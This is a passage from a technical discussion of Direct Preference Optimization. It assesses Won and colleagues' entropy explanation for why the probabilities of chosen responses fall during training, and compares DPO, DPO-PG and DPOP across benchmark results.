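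A developer can't tell the harmless case from the harmful one by plotting the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, because in either case both may fall while the gap between them widens. The developer has to check what the trained policy now produces instead. In the running example this would be C, which annotators prefer, and in the mushroom example it would be the false answer.

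### The entropy explanation

Won and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the entropy of the differential information distribution, which is the normalised ratio of the new policy to the old one. They argue that training concentrates the policy on responses it already favours when this entropy is low, and spreads probability more widely when it is high. Chosen responses usually have high probability under the reference model, so spreading probability makes them less likely. They expect high entropy when annotators judge many qualities at once, such as style, helpfulness and safety.

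The entropy of the evidence distribution doesn't by itself determine whether the policy becomes more spread out or more concentrated than the reference model. In the running example at β = 1, the evidence distribution is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), with an entropy of 1.03, compared with 0.90 for the reference model. The policy spreads out to (0.46, 0.35, 0.19), as the account predicts. Swapping the strengths of A and C leaves the entropy of the evidence at 1.03, but the policy becomes (0.73, 0.22, 0.05), which is more concentrated than the reference model. The result depends on whether the evidence favours responses that were already common under the reference model. Won and colleagues support their claim with a qualitative argument. The claim may hold more often for real text, but it needs some assumption about how the evidence relates to the reference model.

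The account was tested by training Mistral 7B with the reward β log π, which should recover the evidence distribution, and estimating the entropy of the result. On UltraFeedback, the estimates ranged from 464 to 696 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) across four values of β, compared with about 374 for the reference model. On Magpie-Pro, they ranged from 694 to 882, compared with 418 for the reference model. The log-probability of chosen responses fell during DPO training on both datasets, as predicted.

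However, Won and colleagues also estimated the entropy of the evidence from the DPO policies in the same paper, and those estimates support the opposite conclusion. The two methods should agree if training has converged. On Magpie-Pro, the estimates from the policies ranged from 236 to 426, and three of the four were below the reference model's 418. Won and colleagues flag the lowest as a possible outlier caused by unstable measurement, but even without it, the two methods differ by about a factor of two. Response length could also distort the estimates. The entropy of a whole response adds up over its tokens, so a model that starts writing longer answers will usually have a higher entropy.

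They then compared DPO with a variant called DPO-PG, which they designed to sharpen the policy. Each step of DPO-PG raises the log-probability of the chosen responses, after removing any part of the step that would also raise the rejected ones. If high-entropy evidence is important for following open-ended instructions, DPO should do better on such tasks. For Mistral 7B trained on Magpie-Pro, the results on Arena-Hard were:

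| Method | Estimated entropy of the evidence | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.2 | 426 | 18.5% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 236 (possible outlier) | 23.4% |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 376 | 22.4% |
| DPO, β = 0.02 | 334 | 20.1% |
| DPO-PG | 264 | 19.6% |

The DPO run with the highest entropy had the lowest win rate, slightly below DPO-PG's, although their 95% confidence intervals overlap. On Magpie-G27, every DPO run beat DPO-PG, but the run with the highest entropy, 651 nats, again had the lowest win rate among the DPO runs, at 25.4%. The best run had an entropy of 463 nats and a win rate of 30.0%.

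The contrast between the two methods is clearer for the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2. After training on Magpie-Pro, its Arena-Hard win rate was between 33.8% and 36.7% with DPO and 24.9% with DPO-PG. This is good evidence that forcing up the probability of chosen responses can hurt performance on open-ended tasks. It is weaker evidence about entropy, because the DPO-PG update also leaves out the reference model and the weights that DPO gives to individual pairs.

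The October 2025 revision by Won and colleagues attributes changes in log-likelihood to the power relation between policy ratios that their main theorem requires. The theorem assumes that the chosen responses come from the reference model. Under that assumption, their average log-probability must fall regardless of the entropy of the evidence. The revision still uses entropy to explain performance on different kinds of task.

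DPO-PG did better than DPO on eight question-answering benchmarks, most of which test knowledge or reasoning. Gopalan and colleagues' results on MMLU-Pro are consistent with this. They tested DPOP, a variant of DPO that Pal and colleagues designed in 2024 to counter displacement. After training on UltraFeedback, the Llama model answered 32.6% of the questions correctly with DPOP and 27.1% with DPO. Lowering the probability of the chosen response is much more likely to be a mistake when it is the only correct answer than when many other answers would be equally good.
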